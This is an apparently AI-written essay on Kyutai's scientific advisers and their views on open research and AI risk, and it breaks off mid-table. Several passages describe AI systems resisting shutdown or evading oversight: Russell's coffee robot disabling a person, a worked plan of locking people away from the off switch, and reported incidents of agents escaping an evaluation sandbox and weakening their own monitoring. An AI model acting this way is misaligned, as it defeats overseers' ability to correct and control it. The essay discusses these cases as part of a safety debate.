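# Kyutai's scientific advisers: Yann LeCun, Bernhard Schölkopf and Yejin Choi on open research and AI risk

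## The committee and the laboratory it was named to advise

Kyutai is a non-profit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in Paris that publishes its research for anyone to use. It opened on 17 November 2023 with nearly €300 million from three donors. On the same day it presented a Scientific Committee of three prominent researchers from other institutions, Yejin Choi, Yann LeCun and Bernhard Schölkopf. People often call the committee Kyutai's scientific advisory board. All three members have spoken publicly about the risks of AI and about openness in research. LeCun has been the most outspoken, as a critic of the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Little about the committee's workings is public, so it is hard to establish how far the three have shaped Kyutai's work.

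A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. Current chatbots and agents are built on LLMs. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. A developer who releases "open weights" publishes those numbers so that anyone can run or modify the model. In open science, the developer also publishes papers, code and, where possible, training data, so that others can reproduce the work and build on it. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. For example, it might predict what a video-game player will see after turning left. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

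### The launch, the money and the first six researchers

Kyutai launched at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. In its launch press release, Kyutai (2023) named three co-founders: the iliad Group, Xavier Niel's telecoms company; the CMA CGM Group, the shipping company that Rodolphe Saadé runs; and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The two French groups contributed €100 million each. Kyutai gave no separate figure for Schmidt, and *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* (Berthelot and Patel, 2023) described his contribution as undisclosed.

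Kyutai's funding was probably lower than the official figure of nearly €300 million. Its director, Patrick Pérez, said so at a hearing of Paris city councillors on 19 September 2024, according to the transcript, *La recherche sur l’IA a Paris* (Ville de Paris, 2024). Three months later, *Kyutai, le commando français contre l’IA américaine* (Filloux, 2024) still divided €300 million into three equal parts. Pérez's version is preferable because he was correcting his own laboratory's publicity. He also confirmed the €100 million from each French group, so Schmidt's share must be less than that.

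Pérez told the councillors that the donors had no plans to give again, and that a large increase in computing power would use up the endowment sooner. He had started to look for other donors, and he thought that businesses might grow up around Kyutai and return some income to it. The laboratory has since produced a first spin-off, the voice company Gradium. In January 2026 Kyutai (2026) was still thanking the same circle of funders: iliad, CMA CGM and Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's philanthropic bodies.

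Pérez told the councillors he thought Schmidt had funded the laboratory because he wanted strong AI research in Europe for geopolitical reasons, while Niel and Saadé had other investments in the same French ecosystem and would benefit if it did well. Berthelot and Patel noted that Niel and Saadé had both invested early in Mistral AI, the French LLM company. CMA CGM also planned to use AI in its operations, personnel management and customer relations. According to Pérez, the donors get no privileged access to results, but the laboratory does talk to them, which he considered the least it could do given the sums involved.

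Kyutai's scientific team began with six researchers. Alexandre Défossez and Neil Zeghidour specialized in audio, and Edouard Grave had co-led the development of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Hervé Jégou had built widely used tools for searching large collections of images. Laurent Mazaré had moved between finance and Google's DeepMind, and Pérez had run AI research at the car-parts maker Valeo. Défossez, Grave, Jégou and Zeghidour had all worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the Meta laboratory that LeCun founded. LeCun's connection with the team is therefore older than the committee, and any resemblance between his ideas and Kyutai's could come from those years as easily as from any advice he gave afterwards.

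### A commitment to openness from the start

In Kyutai's launch post, the six promised to share models, code and technical details from every project. Pérez similarly told the councillors that open science meant sharing programs, trained models and the know-how behind them. Filloux reported that Kyutai would file no patents and that anyone could build commercial products on its models. Kyutai also released the tools for reproducing the training dataset with its language model Helium 1, according to its home page, so the release went well beyond open weights.

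Pérez attributed this commitment to the team's history. American technology companies, competing with one another, had begun to publish less and share less code, and some of their researchers would not accept it. He told the councillors that free release was not negotiable. Donors and staff therefore firmly supported openness before the advisers could have affected policy, so Kyutai's practice of publishing its work is weak evidence of the committee's influence.

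Kyutai's press release listed "decision-makers in democracies" among the people it hoped to serve, but a permissive licence lets everyone else benefit too. When Pérez asked French media groups for training data, they pointed out that China and the United States would also profit. He told the councillors that this was true, and that it is what open source means.

Pérez raised near-term dangers at the hearing. He worried about dependence on the few companies able to build very large models, and about synthetic text, images and video that pass for real, giving identity theft as an example. Existential risk did not come up at the hearing or in the launch release, whose research agenda covered reliability, interpretation, frugality and evaluation. The laboratory's stated ambition has since grown, and by August 2026 Kyutai said its mission was to "build and democratize artificial general intelligence",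 meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Arguments about existential risk are usually about systems of that kind.

### The three advisers

Yejin Choi, a South Korean computer scientist, works on natural language processing and computer vision. She studies how human intelligence differs from that of large AI models. At the launch she was a professor at the University of Washington, and she had joined the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, in 2018. She had won a MacArthur fellowship in 2022, and *Time* had put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI a few weeks before Kyutai opened.

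The French computer scientist Yann LeCun invented convolutional neural networks, which engineers use mainly to analyse images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with two other researchers. In November 2023 he was a professor at New York University and Chief AI Scientist at Meta. He has since left Meta but kept the professorship, as his entry in ESIEE Paris' *Scientific committee* shows. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company he co-founded in December 2025.

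Bernhard Schölkopf is a German machine learning specialist and a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. When Kyutai opened, he was also an affiliated professor at ETH Zürich and president of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. In May 2026, ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) described him as scientific director both there and at the Max Planck institute. It also named him as a co-founder of KE:SAI, a non-profit laboratory for physical AI that started with money from Kyutai, so he has a tie to Kyutai separate from the committee.

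### An advisory role without published terms

In its press release, Kyutai described the committee in one sentence as three leading AI specialists, then gave their biographies. The release does not specify the committee's duties, powers, terms of office or meeting schedule. In the launch post, the six researchers thanked their donors by name but left out the committee. Cyber Valley, a research cluster on whose board Schölkopf sat, announced his appointment in *Launch of Europe's independent AI research lab*, but most of the text repeats the press release and none of it covers what he would do.

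LeCun also chairs the scientific committee of ESIEE Paris, an engineering school that has made the committee's role public. The committee meets twice a year to advise on strategy, research, partnerships and development, including such matters as research guidelines, new courses and joint projects with companies, but the school makes the decisions. Kyutai's committee probably has a similar standing, since it has the same name and nothing in the launch documents gives it a vote. That is an inference, though, and Kyutai may have asked much less of its advisers than ESIEE does. Even if the three advisers never meet, their reputations lend credibility to a laboratory that is competing with Google and Meta for recruits.

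A governing board can refuse a budget or replace a director, whereas a scientific committee can only warn that a project is weak, and the board can ignore the warning. Who could overrule Kyutai's researchers therefore depends on the laboratory's legal form.

### Legal form and control

Pérez told the councillors that Kyutai was a *fonds de dotation*, a French endowment fund for non-profit work in the general interest, and was preparing to become a *fondation reconnue d'utilité publique*, a foundation of recognised public utility. Founders can create an endowment fund by filing a declaration with the prefecture, the local office of the state. The assets they put in are irrevocably committed to the fund's purpose, according to economie.gouv.fr's *Questions / Réponses*. The fund needs a board of at least three people, including a president, according to a guide for sports bodies from the French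 Olympic committee (CNOSF, 2021). It must also send the prefecture an annual report on its activities.

The status Kyutai was seeking is harder to obtain, because it requires a government decree, and it reduces the founders' control. The Ministère de l'Intérieur et des Outre-mer's *Décret du 2 novembre 2023* (2023) converted a nature-conservation fund, and the law firm Bredin Prat (2026) reported a similar decree of 24 March 2026 for an education fund. Under the official application form, Démarches simplifiées' *Création d'une fondation reconnue d'utilité publique*, directors of the old body may sit on the new board only as part of the founders' group, and that group may not dominate. A model set of statutes caps the founders at a third of the seats and reserves at least another third for members who represent the public interest. Other seats go to "qualified persons", a category that could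 include scientists. Conversion would therefore prevent Niel, Saadé and Schmidt from controlling Kyutai's board between them, and would make it possible for an outside researcher to have a vote.

It is unclear whether the conversion has happened. Kyutai's *Privacy Policy* (2026) calls the laboratory "a foundation (fondation)" and does not mention public utility. The word does not show whether Kyutai has converted, because the French business register also uses it for endowment funds. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), for example, lists an unrelated *fonds de dotation* in the legal category "Fondation". The membership of the governing board is also unclear. Kyutai named no directors in its launch release, and Pérez named none at the hearing.

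There is much firmer evidence about iliad. When Groupe iliad (2024) promoted its executive Aude Durand in March 2024, it credited her with leading the creation of Kyutai. She was also president of Scaleway, the iliad subsidiary whose computers Kyutai uses. Pérez called Scaleway a crucial supplier but denied that it was a partner in developing the models. Filloux described Niel as the project's instigator. One donor thus provided more than a third of the money, the person who organised the laboratory and the computers it uses. This does not show that iliad picks research topics, but a laboratory cannot easily ignore a donor that supplies its money and computers, and there is no sign that any of the three advisers ever had similar leverage.

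### Traces of the committee since 2023

Kyutai published 27 posts between its launch and July 2026, and no title in its blog index concerns the committee or announces a meeting, a new member or a departure. The August 2026 home page doesn't mention the committee either, and the site's menu that year had a page for the team but none for advisers. Pérez did not mention the committee at the hearing, even when an official asked which partners Kyutai worked with. He answered that it worked with nobody, then made an exception for doctoral projects with public laboratories. The question was about partnerships, so the omission may not mean much.

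None of these places contains a first-hand account of how often the committee met or what it reviewed. This does not show that the committee has lapsed, since three advisers who talked to Pérez by telephone twice a year would leave just as little record. The most recent sign that the arrangement continues is second-hand, from ActuIA's *Kyutai*, a profile of the laboratory that the trade publication updated on 5 June 2026. It still called LeCun the laboratory's scientific adviser, but a profile like that can easily carry over a line from the 2023 press release.

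## LeCun's case against existential risk and for open release

LeCun expects machines to match human intelligence in every domain eventually, but he rejects the fear that they will wipe us out. In June 2023 he called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, are deeply worried about it. LeCun bases his view on four claims: LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, engineers can make AI safe step by step as they did with aircraft, and fixed constraints can be built into future systems.

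### Why LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end

LeCun told a conference in India in February 2026, "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs," according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*. He is less definite about timing. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks, gives his estimate for human-level AI as five to ten years. But when asked in February 2026 whether superintelligence was near, he replied "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

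He explained his doubts about LLMs to the Google executive James Manyika in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). An LLM can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A pure LLM also has no world model in which to try out actions before taking them. Developers can correct its mistakes by training it on more answers, but there will always be questions it has not seen.

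LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree, and the next frame will contain 1,000 leaf pixels, each equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A model trained to minimise its squared error on pixels does best by guessing 0.5, or grey, for each leaf pixel. Its error is then 0.25 per pixel, or 250 in total, however long it trains.

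A JEPA uses an encoder, a network that turns the frames into a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor that works only with those numbers. For example, the encoder might output the ball's position, 20 centimetres from the left, and its speed, 10 centimetres per frame. The predictor then predicts a position of 30. If the encoder outputs 31 for the real next frame, the squared error is 1, and further training can reduce it. The encoder has left out the leaves, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. Real encoders find their own features, which are rarely this easy to name. The main difficulty is "collapse", where the encoder outputs the same numbers for every frame, which makes the predictions perfect but useless.

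LeCun says AMI Labs' V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. On 29 October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which a small model well supplied with data represented the world better than an LLM 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are harder for LeCun to explain. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). LeCun had already made an exception for such work in Seoul on 12 October, when he said that current AI replays the knowledge humans have built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발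 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

The exception is principled, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a system can produce many candidates and keep the ones that work. LeCun told Manyika that this is a very primitive form of search, and that systems which do it are no longer pure LLMs. That may be right, but it makes his claim much less reassuring, because much of AI research is mathematics and software. In his July 2024 reply to sceptics, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argued that AI would only have to match the best human AI researchers to become dangerous, because hundreds of thousands of copies could then work on building its successors.

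The evidence supports LeCun better on perception and robots. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) found that the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. LeCun predicted these weaknesses, though 61 successes is a lot for a kind of model he thinks unsuited to the physical world.

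Even if he is entirely right about LLMs, this only postpones the question of risk, because he is trying to build the systems that would replace them. His case therefore depends mostly on the other three claims.

### Intelligence, dominance and the coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. LeCun and Zador accepted other dangers, including AI weapons, lost jobs and greater inequality.

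Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied on Facebook that a machine can resist shutdown without having an instinct to do so. His argument is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gain power. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange.

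Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small probability p that a human will switch it off, but the robot can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the robot earns 1 − p on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button whenever p is above zero.

LeCun replied that Russell's robot would have no interest in survival once it had delivered the coffee. He said that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out safeguards, and only an incompetent one would make it impossible to add more later. He also argued that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second AI built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. He compared the robot to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build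 one.

The second answer solves the toy problem. If the designer subtracts a penalty K for disabling the human, pressing the button earns 1 − K, so the robot won't press it if K is greater than p. But the penalty covers only the harm the designer thought of. Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch. That would hurt no one, so the robot would incur no penalty. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

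LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear, which he took as evidence that people correct bad objectives. Russell took the same episode as evidence that a competent company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both are right, and by the end their positions were fairly close. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective and that designers must be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build something both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify.

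I think his argument is weakest here. On Russell's account, those two properties are connected because a capable system with a bad objective has a reason to prevent people from changing it. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not.

### Aircraft, the Munk Debate and the agents of 2026

LeCun often compares AI to aviation. He wrote in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings and that engineers learned from such mistakes. In Seoul he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He also said that an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take over, because progress is gradual.

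He had made a similar case at the Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, where he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it. Von Wendt (2023) writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Bengio has since cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm.

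The audience backed the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and still backed it by 64% to 36% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners because opinion moved three points their way. The shift is weak evidence of persuasion, because the voting system failed on the night and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Von Wendt noted that nobody knew how many people had replied.

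Bengio's main objection to the aviation comparison is that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. Governments keep amending laws as companies find loopholes, but they might not get many attempts against a superintelligence. LeCun's answer holds only if small failures come first and developers learn enough from them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

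He has a good case on the sandboxes, but his last remark is hard to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had asked them to do that. If LeCun means that they were pursuing the goal they had been given, the incident looks much like Russell's coffee robot. In October OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

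None of this was a catastrophe, and OpenAI has since tightened its containment, which fits LeCun's view that problems get fixed gradually. The earlier gaps in containment fit less well with his 2019 view that competent people would obviously include the safeguards.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun agrees that training alone cannot guarantee how an LLM will behave. He proposes objective-driven AI, in which a system chooses its actions by minimising objective functions that its designers have specified. In a 2025 talk in Paris, he said such systems would be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers have to fine-tune LLMs to behave well, according to the transcript in *AMI not AGI?*. He has not been entirely consistent about LLM safety. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* summarises his view as being that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", but in Seoul he reassured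 his audience that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the six modules in his design. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and an actor proposes actions. The world model takes a state s and an action a and predicts the next state, s′ = f(s, a). Repeating this step predicts the outcome of a whole plan. A cost module scores that outcome, and the actor searches for the plan with the lowest total cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for the task at hand. VentureBeat explained that some costs are hardwired, like pain or hunger in animals. A trainable "critic" handles costs that depend on the current goal.

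Russell's coffee robot can illustrate this. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 point for each second it takes, 1,000 for hitting a person, and 100 for failing to deliver the coffee. A 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way adds an expected penalty of 10 points, unless the robot prevents the shutdown.

| Plan | Time | Guardrail cost | Expected cost of shutdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
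| Drive straight through a bystander | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,020 |
| Go around the bystander | 14 | 0 | 10 | 24 |
| Lock the door so nobody can reach the switch, then go around | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The guardrail stops the robot from running anyone over, but the plan that minimizes its cost function is to lock people out. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but then they have to anticipate the next workaround. So a badly specified cost function does bring the original problem back. Bengio argues more generally that when a system has a goal G and an approximate safety specification S that are hard to satisfy together, its search for a solution will tend to find loopholes in S.

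Modules other than the costs can also fail. Every module except the actor and the hardwired costs is a neural network that learns by gradient descent, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*. A fixed rule against hurting people is only as reliable as the learned model that predicts whether someone will get hurt. JEPA may add another difficulty, since its encoder is designed to discard details that are hard to predict. If one of those details matters for safety, the guardrail cannot take it into account.

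Still, the design has an advantage over fine-tuning, because the system checks every plan against the constraints before it acts, and engineers can read and change the hardwired costs directly. I think it is a promising place to put safeguards, but it doesn't settle what the safeguards should require. Bengio explained in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, that he would rather start with AI that does not pursue goals at all.

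### The case for open release

LeCun told Manyika that research should be open because scientists end up fooling themselves unless others challenge their ideas and repeat their experiments. He adds that good scientists avoid employers who forbid them to publish. He thinks human-level AI is too hard a problem for a small group working in secret, so a laboratory that hides its research mostly slows its own progress. He accepts that safety or geopolitics could justify publishing less, even if the work goes more slowly.

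His other arguments are political. He told *Time* in February 2024 that everyone would come to get their information through AI systems, and that a world with such varied languages, cultures and values could not depend on a few closed ones. He wants many AI systems for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. More recently he has been promoting Tapestry, a project for open-source AI that countries could control themselves. He also signed Mozilla's October 2023 statement, which argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can examine it and find its flaws.

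The same month, LeCun told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and accused leading companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors. On X he wrote that if Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic succeeded with their warnings, a small number of companies would control AI.

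His explanation had changed somewhat by October 2026. He told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded", that effective altruists in AI laboratories, whose movement has long worried about AI risk, were affected by "paranoia", and that telling the public AI could kill everyone was terrible marketing. Different people may have different motives, but a sincere delusion that harms the industry is a different explanation from a clever lobbying strategy, and neither shows that the warnings are wrong.

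LeCun has interests too. When he made the regulatory capture charge, he was still at Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models while its rivals sold access to theirs. Strict rules on open weights would have hurt Meta. He says he had no technical influence on Llama. He left after Meta shifted its focus to catching up on LLMs in 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs benefits if investors believe that LLMs are a dead end and if governments do not slow AI down. But he was working on video prediction long before AMI Labs existed, so the money probably doesn't explain his views.

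### Weights cannot be recalled

The strongest argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back. The developer of a closed model can fix a newly discovered flaw or cut off a user. Bengio points out that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, and anyone with the skill can fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities. Attackers also find weaknesses more easily when they have the whole system.

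At the Munk Debate, LeCun replied that the good guys would have superior AI. Bengio doubts that this is enough, because some kinds of attack favour the attacker. Someone could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it at once, while the defenders would still have to find a cure.

In 2024 Bengio thought that releasing the models of the time was plausibly good for safety because it let academics study them. He was concerned about much more capable systems, and wanted elected governments to decide where to draw the line. By November 2026 he was warning in a CBS News interview (2026) that "We're racing towards huge dangers".

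Much of what LeCun says about science applies to papers and code, which other researchers can check without a powerful model's weights. His arguments about concentrated power and cultural diversity do require open weights, because people cannot adapt or run a model without them. I find those arguments convincing for small models with limited abilities, but they become harder to defend as models approach the human-level AI that LeCun expects.

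## What Choi and Schölkopf say about risk and openness

Choi and Schölkopf have said much more about the faults of existing AI than about superintelligence. Choi argues that models lack common sense and reflect a narrow set of values, while Schölkopf argues that they learn patterns without learning what causes them. Both want research to be widely available. Neither has a known public position on existential risk, so LeCun's view does not necessarily represent the committee's.

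### Choi's case for smaller models

Choi, who has moved to Stanford University since Kyutai's launch, briefed the United Nations Security Council on 24 September 2025. Stanford published her text as *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (2025). She argued that AI developers have put too much effort into scaling, or training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. She accepted that scaling has produced impressive results, but said that only a handful of companies in a few countries can afford it, so everyone else loses the chance to experiment or to decide whose values the models reflect.

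Choi told the council that children get their common sense from observing the world, not from reading endless words. She wants models that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and recognise what they do not know. Her complaint about common sense is somewhat weaker now, because the best models answer nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions correctly. Her point about cost still stands, because a high score does not make a model cheaper to train.

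She also said that leading models do worse in many languages other than English and carry narrow cultural assumptions. In her view, developers can't fix this afterwards and have to rethink the training data, learning objectives and tests. She asked governments to pay for risky research that the market neglects, fellowships and training, and shared infrastructure, including open multilingual datasets and computing power for universities and countries that lack it. UN News (2025) presented the speech as a call to broaden access.

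Choi did not ask companies to release their model weights, and she did not mention extinction or loss of control. She also left out a drawback of her proposal, which is that if a poor university can afford to run a capable model, a criminal can too.

### Delphi and the single moral answer

In 2021 Choi's team tried to teach ordinary moral judgement to a model called Delphi. A user described an action in a few words and Delphi returned a verdict, such as "it's bad". According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the team trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They took these unchanged from existing collections on social norms, moral dilemmas in short stories, and racist or sexist bias. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, had supplied the judgements.

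Critics replied within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), pointing out that many of Delphi's verdicts were not moral ones. Its verdicts included that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule. The critics also doubted that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Without such a sample, a high score on test questions shows only that the model predicts crowdworkers' answers well.

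The team had called the judgements "descriptive", meaning that they record what people think and do not settle what is right. That answers part of the criticism, but a single verdict still hides disagreement, as it would if 60 out of 100 crowdworkers thought an action was fine and 40 thought it was wrong.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Choi worked on that problem with Taylor Sorensen and others in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect a range of human values instead of one averaged set, and the paper defines three forms of it. Suppose 60% of a country's adults think eating meat is acceptable, 30% think it is wrong and 10% are unsure.

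An Overton-pluralistic model gives one answer that sets out every reasonable position. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model faithfully represents a particular perspective when someone asks for it, such as that of a livestock farmer or a Buddhist monk. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as the population does. If researchers asked it 1,000 times whether eating meat is acceptable, about 600 answers would say that it is, 300 that it is wrong and 100 that it is hard to say.

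The distributional model would be useful for simulating an opinion poll but would make an odd adviser, since the view a user hears would depend on chance. The Overton model suits advice better, but somebody has to decide which positions count as reasonable, and that is often what people disagree about. With a steerable model, nobody has to make that decision until a user asks for a hateful perspective.

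The usual way of training chatbots does not aim at any of the three. Developers collect people's preferences between answers and train the model on the pooled results. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) points out that this may build in a consensus. It also compared how closely models followed an organisation's way of making decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly on this measure were about equally accurate. A model can therefore give the expected answers while applying somebody else's values, which a test of the answers alone will miss.

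Researchers have made some progress on the Overton form. An earlier system needed a base model, several models trained on particular communities and another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present several perspectives itself, which is close to what Choi asked for at the UN.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

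Asking another company's chatbot for a second opinion helps only if it answers differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a study on which Choi was the last author, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and chose 100 for the main experiment. Each of 25 models answered each of these questions 50 times, with settings that encourage variety.

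To compare the answers, the researchers turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two texts with the same meaning have a similarity close to 1, and answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers centred on a river and a smaller group on a weaver.

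The study also looked at how AI systems judge answers. For each example, 25 people gave ratings or chose between two answers. The models that developers use as automatic judges matched these human judgments less closely when people disagreed with one another. Developers who train new models to score well with such judges may be teaching those models consensus preferences that many users do not share.

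In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined three of the central results. They found that the metaphors about time do not really form two clusters. They also objected to the baseline, because two descriptions of a slim iPhone case will both mention a phone, a case and slimness, and so will resemble each other far more than they resemble a poem, whoever wrote them. They attributed much of the measured similarity to this shared subject matter, although some of the effect remained. They left open whether the hivemind is real, but showed that changing the prompt reliably produces more varied answers, so retraining is not the only remedy.

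The baseline objection is serious, and *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale. But the objection does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when they described the case, since the prompt had not suggested those words. A good next test would be to give the same questions to a few hundred people and see how similar their answers are.

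The result matters for LeCun's comparison between AI systems and a varied press, because ten newspapers do little for democracy if they all print the same article. Open weights let people change a model, but if Jiang and colleagues are even partly right, people would have to change it deliberately to make its answers differ from those of other models.

### Schölkopf on correlation and cause

Schölkopf thinks machine learning works best when the future looks like the past. He said in Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019) that the great successes in object recognition and translation all came in such settings, and that machines were poor at applying what they had learned to a related but different problem.

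Suppose a drug halves the risk of dying from an illness, and a hospital gives it to 100 severely ill patients but not to 100 mildly ill ones. Of those who take the drug, 20 die, and of those who don't, 2 die. A model trained only on who took the drug and who died would put the death rate for people on the drug at 20%. If the hospital then gave the drug to everyone, the model would predict 40 deaths among the next 200 patients. With the same mix of severe and mild cases, there would actually be 21 deaths, 20 among the severe cases and 1 among the mild ones. The prediction is wrong because the link between the drug and death came mostly from the doctors' choice of patients, which has changed. A causal model would represent the severity of the illness as a cause of both treatment and death, and could predict the effect of the new policy.

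The hard part is finding the right causal model. About a year after ChatGPT appeared, Schölkopf said in *Don't chase after the Americans*, an interview with the German academy of sciences Leopoldina, that data alone cannot reveal causes. Researchers have to intervene by changing one variable and watching what happens to another. The hospital could do this by giving the drug to a random half of its patients. When nobody can intervene, changes that happen on their own are sometimes enough.

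His team used this idea to look for planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star dims the light very slightly, but a fault in the telescope can have the same effect. The team estimated the telescope's faults from its readings of other stars. Schölkopf said in Zientzia.eus' *It is essential to discuss and reflect on artificial intelligence* that this method found between 20 and 30 planets, which other methods later confirmed.

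Schölkopf told Leopoldina that LLMs were fascinating, but warned that people credit them with properties they don't have. His argument applies most clearly to a model that only reads text. An agent that edits a program, runs it and looks at the result is intervening in a small way. The agents of 2026 can therefore learn about some causes that are not evident from their training text.

### Can AI agents share a lake?

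Schölkopf's most direct contribution to AI safety research is an experiment on cooperation called GovSim. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues gave five agents, all running on the same LLM, a shared resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided privately how much to catch and then discussed the results. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishery collapsed.

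The fish left in the lake double by the next month, so the agents can catch up to half the stock without shrinking it. From a full lake of 100 tons, they can take 50 tons, or 10 each. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow back only to 80, and the safe catch falls to 40. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, used the same mathematics. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model and counted how often the resource lasted the full 12 months.

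| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
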